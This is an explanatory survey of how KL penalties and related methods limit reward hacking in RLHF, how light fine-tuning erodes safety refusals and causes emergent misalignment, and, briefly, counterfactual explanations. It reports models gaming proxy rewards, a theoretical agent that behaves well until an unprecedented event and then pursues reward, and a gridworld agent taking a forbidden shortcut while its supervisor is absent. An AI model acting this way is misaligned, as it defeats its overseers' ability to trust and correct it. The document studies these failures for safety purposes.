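A model can forget even when training rewards the right answers. When the reward is wrong, the model can also get worse at the task it is training on, so developers often add a KL penalty to limit the damage.

The problem is most familiar from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and RL trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, the language model can score well while failing at what the designers wanted the proxy to measure, which is called reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the examples of models that write long, confident answers that are no more helpful, or repeat rare tokens because the reward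 model happens to score them highly.

### The objective and its optimum

With the penalty, training tries to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where π is the model in training, r(y) is the reward for answer y, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The reference model π₀ is usually the model as it was before RL. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this objective to the theory of optimal control and credits Ziegler and colleagues (2019) and Korbak and colleagues (2022) with adopting it for language models. The case for it is that the reward model learned from answers like the base model's, so its scores should be most reliable for those answers.

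The objective has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the objective gives J(π) = β ln Z − β D_KL(π‖π\*). Only the last term depends on π, and it is zero when π equals π\*. The best model under the penalty is therefore the base model with the probability of each answer multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled.

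Suppose one answer in a million exploits a fault in the reward model and scores 10, while every other answer scores 0. With a KL penalty weight of β = 2, the optimal model gives the exploit about once in 6,700 answers. With β = 1, it gives the exploit 2.2% of the time, and with β = 0.5, 99.8% of the time. Weakening the penalty by a factor of four makes a rare exploit almost the only answer, and nobody can tell where that shift will occur without knowing how wrong the reward is.

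### Real quality rises and then falls

Human judgements are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on its labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised GPT-3 models against each proxy and tracked the large reward model's score, which they called the gold score.

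They used RL and also best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model unchanged, generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The KL of best-of-n from the base model is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing among 1,000 answers costs about 5.9 nats. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of D_KL(π‖π₀), they found that these curves fit the gold score:

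$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\ln d).$$

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. If a = 1 and b = 0.2, best-of-n would do best at 6.25 nats and lose its whole gain by 25 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 6 nats, and it correctly predicted scores up to 10 nats. Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave better gold scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL curve also fits methods such as DPO, which train on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

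Turning down the optimisation would move a model back towards the base model, which would improve a model past the peak but worsen one short of it. The base model is not the best model on the curve.

KL was also a poor way to rank the two methods. RL reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-n, despite using far more KL. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes add KL without affecting either score, while a tiny, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially and add little KL.

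Those experiments had no KL penalty. When the team added one to RL, the gold score at any given KL stayed about the same. The penalty made the model settle at a smaller KL, much as stopping the training early would. It also raised the proxy score at each KL, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. The team warns that this result may depend heavily on training settings. Lambert disagrees with it, holding that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL.

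A more recent experiment is consistent with Gao and colleagues' findings. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on the scores of a judge model, with penalty weights from 0 to 0.1. According to a stronger judge, all the resulting models hacked the reward to a similar degree.

The original model may also be the wrong reference for the KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) periodically replaces the reference model with the current one, so the penalty restricts only how far the model moves between resets. In RLHF, this worked better than penalizing distance from the original model, whether that penalty stayed fixed or weakened over time. With resets, the model can end up far from the original, so the benefit can't come from keeping the total change small.

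### When the reward has heavy tails

A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the real value of an answer and X is the error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^{sx}·P(X > x) grows without limit for every s > 0. They prove that if the reward for the base model's answers is heavy-tailed, there are models whose average reward is as high as you like and whose KL from the base model is as small as you like.

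Suppose the error exceeds t with probability t⁻² for every t above 1, so that errors larger than t average 2t. The table shows two ways to raise the average reward by making huge errors more common.

| Size of error | Probability under the base model | Probability after training | Gain in average reward | KL in nats, altered model first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 0.001 | about 20 | 0.0105 |
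| Above 10⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 0.00001 | about 20 | 0.00015 |

Exploiting the larger errors brings the same gain with about 70 times less KL. In general, raising the chance of an error above t to 10/t adds about 20 to the average and requires a KL of about (10/t)(ln 10t − 1) nats. This KL approaches zero as t grows. If the error instead had a light tail, exceeding t with probability e⁻ᵗ, adding 20 to the average would require at least 17 nats.

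The real value of the answers hardly changes in these examples, because at least 999 answers in 1,000 come from the same distribution as before. By Pinsker's inequality, a small KL still keeps the exploits rare. But a developer who saw the reward rise sharply while the KL stayed near zero would wrongly conclude that the model had improved greatly at little risk.

For light-tailed errors, the same work gives a reason to allow more change. If V and X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the optimal model's real value grows without limit as β approaches zero, so a strong penalty would only hold back real improvement. However, the independence assumption is doubtful, and the authors themselves think it fails in practice.

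They also tested two real reward models for heavy tails, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B. The tests used 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The rewards looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for Starling on random tokens. They then searched for sequences that Starling scored unusually highly. The best one was so improbable for the chat model that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. Doing so would raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

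These results suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. Even with heavy tails, training may not find the models the theorem describes. Kwa and colleagues expect ordinary RL to increase both reward and KL instead. Capping the reward would rule out the problem, because a bounded reward has no heavy tail.

### When the base model only imitates safe behaviour

A KL penalty is only as good as the base model it keeps the agent close to. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* considers a base model that imitates people whom we trust never to do something terrible. Training by imitation makes KL(people‖base) small, and the penalty makes KL(agent‖base) small, but together these don't limit KL(agent‖people). Suppose the people never take a certain action, the base model takes it 1% of the time, and the agent copies the base model exactly. Then KL(people‖base) is about 0.01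 and KL(agent‖base) is zero, but KL(agent‖people) is infinite.

The gap matters most in situations that the training data doesn't cover, where a careful imitator can't rule much out. Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell prove this for an ideal Bayesian imitator. It considers every computable hypothesis about how people act and halves a hypothesis's initial weight for each extra bit in the program that expresses it. Any hypothesis that fits the data has a variant that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event and then predicts reward-maximizing actions, so data from before the event can't count against the variant.

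If the switch adds Δ bits to the program, the variant keeps at least 2^(−Δ) of the original hypothesis's weight. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then pursue reward with a total KL divergence of at most Δ ln 2 nats. For a 100-bit switch, that is at most about 69 nats over the rest of the agent's lifetime, or about 0.00007 nats per action over a million actions.

Training on more human behaviour barely helps. As the data grows, the simplest event that hasn't yet happened takes more bits to describe, so the switch needs more bits too. But the length of that description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

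Nobody can build this ideal imitator, so the team tested a weaker form of the argument on Mixtral 8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. They trained agents to play a teacher in conversations of 256 tokens, with Mixtral playing the student. The reward was how positive the student's replies were, as scored by a small sentiment model. Each agent had a strict KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

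The agents, playing the teacher, learned to send empty messages, because these tended to draw empty replies, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. The first empty messages added a lot to the KL divergence, but once the pattern was established, Mixtral itself assigned a high probability to more of them. The agents with a KL budget of 20 nats also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. In longer conversations with the same budgets, empty messages were at least as frequent, although the KL per token was lower.

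GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the unmodified model's conversations to those of the 10-nat agents 85% of the time and to those of the 20-nat agents 89% of the time. It also preferred the 10-nat agents to the 20-nat agents in 82% of comparisons, so tightening the budget helped. But a silent teacher is probably rarer in real conversations than one in 22,000 (roughly e¹⁰). If so, the 10-nat agents had moved further from real people than from Mixtral's imitation of them.

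This supports the claim that an agent can exploit simple behaviours that an imitator fails to rule out. The theory also requires the highest-reward behaviour to be simple in general. The experiment does not test this, because silence was simple for reasons specific to this reward.

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as the reference model. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses give an action probabilities of 10%, 2% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%, so an agent with finite KL divergence from the imitator can never take that action. When the hypotheses disagree, these minimums add up to less than one, and the imitator uses the remaining probability to ask a person for help.

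With high probability, the true description of the trusted people stays in the plausible set. The pessimistic imitator then never gives an action more probability than the people would, so a KL limit relative to the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit relative to the people. Requests for help also become rarer over time. But like the Bayesian imitator, this one is impossible to compute, and the team knows of no practical approximation. Staying close to human behaviour could prevent an agent from doing much better than people.

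### Small changes in action, large changes in outcome

Small changes to an agent's action probabilities can add up over many steps and leave it in very different circumstances. Suppose a base policy (a rule for choosing actions) steps left or right with equal probability, while the agent steps right 55% of the time. The KL divergence between the two is only 0.005 nats per step. After 1,000 steps, the agent is on average 100 places to the right of its start, while the base policy ends within 32 places of its start about two-thirds of the time.

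In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) found the same pattern in a simulator of patients with diabetes. The proxy reward prioritized saving money on insulin. A policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the base policy was close to it action by action, but left patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

They therefore propose penalising change in the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there, with less weight on later steps. They also replace KL with the χ² divergence:

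$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_0} - 1\right],$$

where μ_π and μ₀ are the occupancy measures of the agent and the base policy. Let ρ be the correlation between the proxy U and the true reward V in the states and actions of the base policy, and let σ_U and σ_V be their standard deviations there. If training changes the average rewards by ΔU and ΔV, then

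$$\frac{\Delta V}{\sigma_V} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta U}{\sigma_U} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

With a correlation of 0.8, a χ² of 1 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation, the true reward must rise by at least half a standard deviation. With a χ² of 4, the lower bound falls to −0.25 standard deviations, so the same proxy gain no longer guarantees any improvement in the true reward. The team also proves that almost none of the penalties based only on action probabilities can give such a lower bound.

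χ² grows with the ratio between the new and old probabilities, while KL grows only with its logarithm. In the heavy-tailed example, both changes have a χ² of about 100, although their KLs differ by a factor of 70. Raising the average of any reward by k standard deviations requires a χ² of at least k². A limit on χ² therefore prevents catastrophic Goodhart whenever the reward has a finite standard deviation under the base policy.

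Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in four simulated environments. In the tomato gridworld, a robot earns true reward for watering plants, but the proxy also rewards standing in a spot where all the plants appear watered.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
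| Proxy, KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Proxy, χ² on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

*Median true reward over five runs. Higher is better.*

Every penalty in the table prevented the collapse that followed training on the proxy alone, which is good evidence for staying close to a trusted policy when the reward is wrong. The results also depended on what the penalty measured. In the glucose simulator, penalising changes in action probabilities gave no improvement over the base policy, while the χ² penalty on states and actions gained about 86% as much as training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, the same χ² penalty gained only 11% as much as training on the true reward, so it prevented the collapse but gave up most of the possible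 improvement. The table also shows each penalty at its best strength, but a developer who couldn't measure the true reward would have to guess that strength.

For a chatbot that gives a single answer, penalties on actions and on outcomes are equivalent, because the answer is both the action and the outcome. In an RLHF experiment, training with a χ² penalty scored 16.94 and with a KL penalty 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the base model and 9.16 for training without a penalty. The difference between the χ² and KL scores is small relative to the variation between runs. Laidlaw and colleagues expect action and outcome penalties to differ for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

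### When improvement is as far away as the hack

Any penalty on distance from the base policy relies on harmful behaviour being further away than useful behaviour, or at least gaining too little reward to outweigh the penalty. Suppose the base policy scores 0 on the proxy, an excellent policy scores 5 at a distance of 4, and a reward hack scores 20 at a distance of 5. No single penalty can select the excellent policy, because it beats the base policy only if the penalty per unit of distance is below 1.25 and beats the hack only if the penalty is above 15.

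In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) looked for this problem in four gridworlds. For each of ten training runs, they checked whether any penalty on the occupancy measure would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both a safe starting policy and a reward-hacking one. They tested penalties based on KL and the square root of χ², each with two ways of turning the trained networks into policies.

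In a game about collecting diamonds instead of rocks, no run had a suitable penalty. One existed in 0–60% of runs of a box-moving game, depending on the set-up, and in 0–30% of runs of a tomato-watering game. The share was highest, at 40–100%, in a game where an agent could take a forbidden shortcut when its supervisor was absent.

This test is stricter than the one Laidlaw and colleagues used, because it requires the best policy rather than just an improvement on the base policy. It also compares three fixed policies without training a new one under the penalty, so it doesn't rule out a useful compromise. But it is direct evidence against the third premise, that harm increases with the amount of change in behaviour.

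Opryshko and colleagues' own method filters experiences rather than limiting distance. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, the agent simulates further training with and without that experience and scores the two resulting policies with its current estimate of reward. It discards the experience if training on it produces the lower-scoring policy. In the four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, this performed about as well as training on the true reward. The method needs some initial data free of hacking, and it made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower. It also can't reject a hack if the agent's current reward estimate for it is already high.

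### Keeping or dropping the penalty

According to Lambert, a KL penalty towards a reference model was still the most popular way to restrain RLHF training in 2026. But many teams have dropped it when training models to reason, where a program can often check whether an answer is correct. Lambert's reasons are that rewards from such checks are harder to over-optimise than a learned reward model, and that longer training runs benefit from letting the model explore further from its starting point.

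*MiMo* (2025), the technical report on an open reasoning model, states that removing the KL penalty did not destabilise training. *Olmo 3* (2025), on another open model, calls removal common practice and reports that it led to neither overoptimisation nor instability. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the penalty but varies its strength by subject, and reports that a weak penalty or none at all could give better results in mathematics.

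A checker that gives 0 or 1 can't make heavy-tailed errors, so the argument against KL penalties based on such errors doesn't apply to it. It can still accept wrong answers, and a weak penalty would do little to stop a model from exploiting them. With β = 0.1, the optimal model multiplies the base model's odds of giving an accepted answer rather than a rejected one by about 22,000. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes KL control as a last-resort hedge that limits the damage from a wrong reward without repairing it, and recommends improving the reward directly.

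Some comparisons may also have underrated the penalty because teams estimate the KL from sampled tokens, and one common method gives a biased gradient. *DeepSeek-V3.2* explains that when tokens have become much less likely than under the reference model, the gradient that raises their probability can grow without limit, which makes training unstable. In *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), Qwen2.5 7B trained on mathematics did better with every unbiased method tested than with the biased one.

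Training without a penalty towards the base model can still limit change, because many RL methods separately restrict how far each update moves from the model that generated the latest answers. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO, a common RL method, collapsed without a KL penalty of this kind when the reward came only at the end of a task. Such a penalty stabilises training, but many small updates can still move the model far from where it started.

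## Light fine-tuning that weakens safety training

Even brief fine-tuning on harmless data can make a chat model comply with harmful requests it used to refuse. Developers want to keep those refusals, so the first premise, that the starting system is acceptable, mostly holds here. The evidence mainly bears on the other three premises.

### Harmless data and lost refusals

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an early demonstration from 2023, in which Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B on Alpaca and Dolly, two general-purpose collections of instructions and answers. Both models gave more harmful responses on average than before.

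In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in newer models. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on harmless Alpaca examples, either adjusting all the weights or using LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a compact correction to each matrix.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful compliance | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.2 | 68.6 |
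| All weights, 100 examples | 75.4 | 55.0 |
| All weights, 5,000 examples | 71.2 | 28.0 |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4 | 68.2 |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8 | 65.3 |

*Percentages, averaged over two training runs. Guessing would score 25 on MMLU.*

With LoRA, less training was safer, which is consistent with answering "yes" to the strength question. When all the weights were trained, 100 examples damaged refusals as much as 5,000 did, though training on 5,000 also destroyed most of the model's general knowledge. The table doesn't show how much each model learned from Alpaca, so we can't tell from it whether LoRA is the safer way to reach a given goal.

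Starting from a safer model didn't help much. Guo's team trained Llama on about 10,000 extra examples of refusals, which cut its compliance with harmful requests to zero, but training on 100 harmless examples then raised it to 59.6%. Ten safety examples brought compliance back to zero, and starting each reply with "I'm sorry" cut it from 59.6% to 2.1%, so the model evidently still had most of what it needed to refuse.

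Guo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning disrupts only the last step, in which the model turns its internal representation of a harmful request into a refusal. As evidence, they copied the final layer's activation from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than the quick recovery. A model computes its next word almost directly from that activation, so copying it nearly copies the answer.

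### Training on the model's own answers

Fraser and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning weakens safety because of the new content or because of training itself. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on about 14,600 question–answer pairs from each of Alpaca and Dolly, then tested them on 440 unsafe requests. Harmful compliance rose substantially in every case. As a control, they had the Llama model answer the same questions and trained it on its own answers, which weakened safety far less. With the Dolly questions, the model was slightly safer after one pass through the data, but by the end of training it was slightly less safe than when it began.

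This is likely because the gradients of the log-probability average to zero over a model's own outputs, so training on a large, fresh sample of them does not push the weights in any consistent direction. Repeated passes over one fixed sample can still cause drift, as they did in the Countdown experiment in *Retaining by Doing*.

This control supports the third premise, that harm grows with the amount of change in behaviour, because answers the model would have given anyway require little change. The support is indirect, since the team didn't measure KL divergence. Human answers also differ from the model's in both format and content, and either could matter.

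Small differences between such experiments mean little, since one set-up gave a harmful compliance rate of 73% or 82% depending only on the random seed. Fine-tuning GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's interface lowered its harmful compliance, which the team attributes to safeguards OpenAI had added.

### Weight drift and sudden collapse

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how far Qwen3 8B's weights moved in directions associated with unsafe behaviour as it trained on 5,000 Dolly examples. They also scored the safety of its answers during training. The weights first moved quickly, from 0 to about 6 units, while the safety score fell only from 5 to 4. The weights then moved more slowly, but the score fell below 1.

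The same amount of weight change therefore did much more harm late in training than early on. This counts against the second premise, that measured size tracks change in behaviour, even when size is measured along a direction chosen for its link to safety. Peng and colleagues found a similar sudden drop in safety with random weight changes. Stopping early would have kept most of this model's safety, but an engineer who extrapolated from the first part of the run would have greatly underestimated the later damage.

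### How curvature could bend training towards harm

A random update to a model's billions of weights should almost never disturb its refusals. Springer and colleagues explain that real training disturbs them because the update changes direction as it grows.

Write g for the slopes of the fine-tuning loss at the start, and H for the matrix that says how those slopes change as the weights move. If training follows the slope downhill for a time t, the weights move by

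$$\Delta\theta(t) \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,Hg.$$

The first term is a straight line, and the second bends it. The account then needs three conditions:

1. Safety depends mainly on a few directions, in which the Fisher matrix for safe answers is large.
2. The first update, −g, almost completely avoids those directions.
3. The bend, Hg, points partly into them.

Under these conditions, movement into the sensitive directions grows as t². The loss of safety is roughly proportional to the square of that movement, so it grows as t⁴.

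Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, both starting at zero, and safety has a sensitivity of 100 to b and none to a. The fine-tuning loss is −a − 0.2ab. At first, only raising a reduces this loss, so someone who checked only the first update would predict no harm to safety. Once a is positive, raising b reduces the loss too. After training for time t, a has moved by about t and b by about 0.1t², so safety has fallen by about ½ × 100 × (0.1t²)², or 0.5t⁴ nats. This is 0.03 nats at t = 0.5 and 0.5 nats at t = 1.

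The example shows that the mechanism is possible. Springer and colleagues go further and call the loss of safety "structurally inevitable" under their conditions, but their proof leaves an error term of order t³. Near the start of training, this term is larger than the t⁴ effect and could cancel it. They also found that the third condition took too much computation to measure in real models, and their experiments don't track how the loss of safety grows with time.

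Other evidence is mixed. Guo and colleagues selected the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. Training on them still raised Llama's harmful compliance to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples, so avoiding conflict at the outset reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. The drift that Wang and colleagues measured was fast at first and then slowed, whereas movement that grows as t² should speed up. They may not have measured drift in the directions where the Fisher matrix is large, so this isn't a direct test.

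Guo's team also found that extra safety training made the model's refusals about 100 times less sensitive to weight changes in most layers. This seems to conflict with the idea that safety training leaves refusals in sharply curved directions. Harmless fine-tuning then raised the sensitivity to changes in one last-layer matrix 11-fold. However, the team measured sensitivity on examples from the safety training. On those examples, the slope of the loss is small when the model predicts the refusals confidently and grows as the model becomes less confident. The increase in sensitivity may therefore be as much a result of the lost refusals as a cause of them.

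### The overlap score

If the Fisher matrix identifies the sensitive directions, it should be possible to tell a dangerous weight change from a harmless one without looking at its norm. Springer and colleagues compute an overlap score,

$$\text{overlap} = \delta^{\top} F\,\delta,$$

where F is their compressed estimate of the Fisher matrix for safe answers and δ is the weight change, compressed in the same way. Apart from the compression and a factor of two, this is the KL formula for small weight changes, applied to safety.

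They fine-tuned two models on seven datasets, and a judge model rated the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3 1.7B, all weights | Qwen3 1.7B, LoRA | Llama 3.2 3B, all weights | Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, random | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
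| School mathematics | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, known to be damaging | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

When all the weights could change, the two kinds of bad advice had overlap scores similar to those of the openly harmful data, and the three ordinary datasets scored much lower. But the score didn't clearly separate the damaging Alpaca subset from the ordinary data. On Qwen, it arguably also failed for the mathematics data, which did nearly as much harm as bad advice despite its low overlap. With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship to harm. The team suspects that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weights, which would make the original Fisher matrix a poor guide.

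These results partly support a version of the second premise in which sensitivity determines size. The team says the score can be used to assess risk before deployment from the dataset and the Fisher matrix alone. But calculating it also requires the finished weight change, so the score is available only after training.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can make a model comply with harmful requests, and it can also make the model volunteer harmful answers to ordinary questions. Betley and colleagues discovered the second effect by training GPT-4o only on insecure code, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. The model then suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated eradicating humanity. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow task produces bad behaviour far outside that task. Others have since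 produced it by training on incorrect advice, and even on data that looks harmless, such as unpopular aesthetic preferences.

Domingues's team trained eight open models on each of 13 such datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They excluded test questions from the same domain as the training data. If a behaviour's rate rises from r to r′, their measure of susceptibility is

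$$\frac{r'-r}{1-r},$$

so a rise from 20% to 60% scores 0.5. The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B. The two newest models had the lowest scores, though the training method reached fewer parts of the Qwen model, which might explain its result. When the team trained the models on good answers to the same questions, susceptibility was close to zero. The same amount of training on the same prompts was therefore harmful or harmless depending on the answers.

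The usual test for emergent misalignment has only eight questions. Averaged over the eight models, the score on that test after training on insecure code was 0.00, although discrimination had risen by 0.18 on the team's scale. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the usual test, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. A single rate is a fair guide to how much a model has changed but may not show which behaviours have changed, and the third premise depends on both.

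Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how robust the phenomenon is. They trained Qwen2.5 14B on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on risky advice again. The first round produced broad misalignment. About 40 examples of sound advice then appeared to reverse it, and the model seemed to resist the second round of risky advice. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the team matched the lengths, the resistance disappeared and the model became misaligned again. They also found that a sudden turn in the direction of training, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment, didn't coincide with changes in behaviour. Rao and colleagues tested only one model and don't deny that the effect exists. Their results mainly undermine claims about how easily it can be reversed and what happens inside the model.

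### Why the narrow lesson is hard to learn

A model could in principle learn to give bad financial advice without changing in any other way, but this rarely happens. Soligo and colleagues' explanation, reported in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026), is that general misalignment needs a weight change with a smaller norm than narrow misalignment does, and is a more stable solution.

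That would be a direct counterexample to the minimality assumption. Suppose a weight change of length 3 makes a model give bad advice on every subject, and restricting the bad advice to finance takes a further change of length 4 in a perpendicular direction. The narrow solution then has a total length of 5. Both solutions fit the financial examples, but the shorter one does more harm.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule for one narrow task to look for better solutions. They found no strong run that fitted the training data equally well and stayed better aligned on other questions. Both results count against the fourth premise, that the smallest change that passes the test also serves the purpose, because the training data doesn't specify where the new behaviour should stop.

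### Five safeguards compared

A company that lets customers fine-tune its models needs to prevent broad misalignment without stopping the models from learning. Kaczér's team compared five ways to do this, mainly on Qwen2.5 7B:

- a KL penalty for moving away from the original model on the training data
- a penalty on changes in activations
- adding an "evil" steering vector during training, so that the weights have less reason to move that way themselves
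- a system prompt that tells the model to be evil during training, for the same reason
- mixing in ordinary questions with good answers, amounting to 5% extra data

For the last of these, they tried both random and selected examples. They selected examples whose answers were much less probable under misaligned models than under the original model, and they left out refusals.

| Safeguard | Broad misalignment | Narrow task learned | Incoherent answers | Altered arithmetic |
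|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 | 34.0 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Activation penalty | 18.8 | 36.0 | 17.8 | 34.0 |
| Steering vector | 0.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 | 35.3 |
| System prompt | 11.5 | 34.6 | 14.0 | 35.6 |
| Random extra data | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 | 33.9 |
| Selected extra data | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 | 35.7 |

*Percentages. The first three columns average four datasets of insecure code or bad advice, and the second shows how often the model gave the bad answers it was trained to give. The last column is accuracy on harmless problems in which symbols such as + and × swap meanings.*

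The KL penalty prevented most of the broad misalignment by keeping the model close to the original. But it also stopped the model from learning the altered arithmetic, a harmless task that requires confident answers to change. This is evidence against the third premise, since a large change in behaviour can be harmless. The penalty didn't hurt performance on questions in Faroese, where the original model scored zero. The model reached 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. This may be because the original model was unsure of its Faroese answers but confident about ordinary arithmetic.

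Selected extra data did best overall. It reduced broad misalignment slightly more than the KL penalty did and still let the model learn both the narrow task and the arithmetic. This is probably because the penalty applies to the training examples, where the customer wants the model to change, while the extra data trains the model on what to preserve elsewhere. The steering vector prevented more misalignment than either but interfered with reinforcement learning (RL). On school mathematics, a smaller Qwen model improved from 66% to 91% with ordinary RL, stayed at 66% with a weak version of the vector and fell to 38% with a stronger one.

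Most of these figures come from single runs, and the team tested for broad misalignment with only eight questions in three formats. Kaczér and colleagues also cite Soligo's finding that misalignment soon spreads again if training continues without the KL penalty. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Dubiński and colleagues in which some safeguards produced models that passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt contained cues from the harmful training data.

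## Counterfactual explanations that change as little as possible

A counterfactual explanation, such as telling a rejected loan applicant that an income of £45,000 would have been enough, can do harm only through the person who receives it. Its possible side effects are that the advice fails when they follow it, misleads them about what matters, or requires something they can't do.

### The nearest approved application

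Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed these explanations as a way to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without the company having to reveal how its model works. For an applicant x, a model f and a desired score y′, they search for the input x′ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2 + d(x,x').$$

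The first term penalises missing the desired score, and the second penalises distance from the real applicant. In practice, they solve for x′ repeatedly and raise λ until the score is close enough.

Suppose a bank approves anyone for whom 0.6a + 0.8b is at least 10, where a is income and b is savings, in convenient units. An applicant at (8, 4) scores 8. The nearest approved point is (9.2, 5.6), at a distance of 2. If d is the squared distance, the search stops after moving 1 unit when λ = 1, 1.8 units when λ = 9 and 1.98 units when λ = 99. As λ grows, the stopping point approaches the threshold from the refused side, and nothing in the objective rewards going past it.

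The idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis. On his account, "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true when B holds in the possible worlds most like ours in which A happened. Wachter and colleagues work backwards from the approval to find the nearest circumstances that would produce it. They note that philosophers have never agreed on how to measure closeness between worlds. The same difficulty arises with minimal change in belief revision.

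Which change is smallest depends on how distance is measured. In the loan example, the point (9.2, 5.6) is 2 units away by Euclidean distance, while raising savings alone takes 2.5. If distance is instead the sum of the absolute changes, (9.2, 5.6) is 1.2 + 1.6 = 2.8 units away, so raising savings alone is the smaller change.

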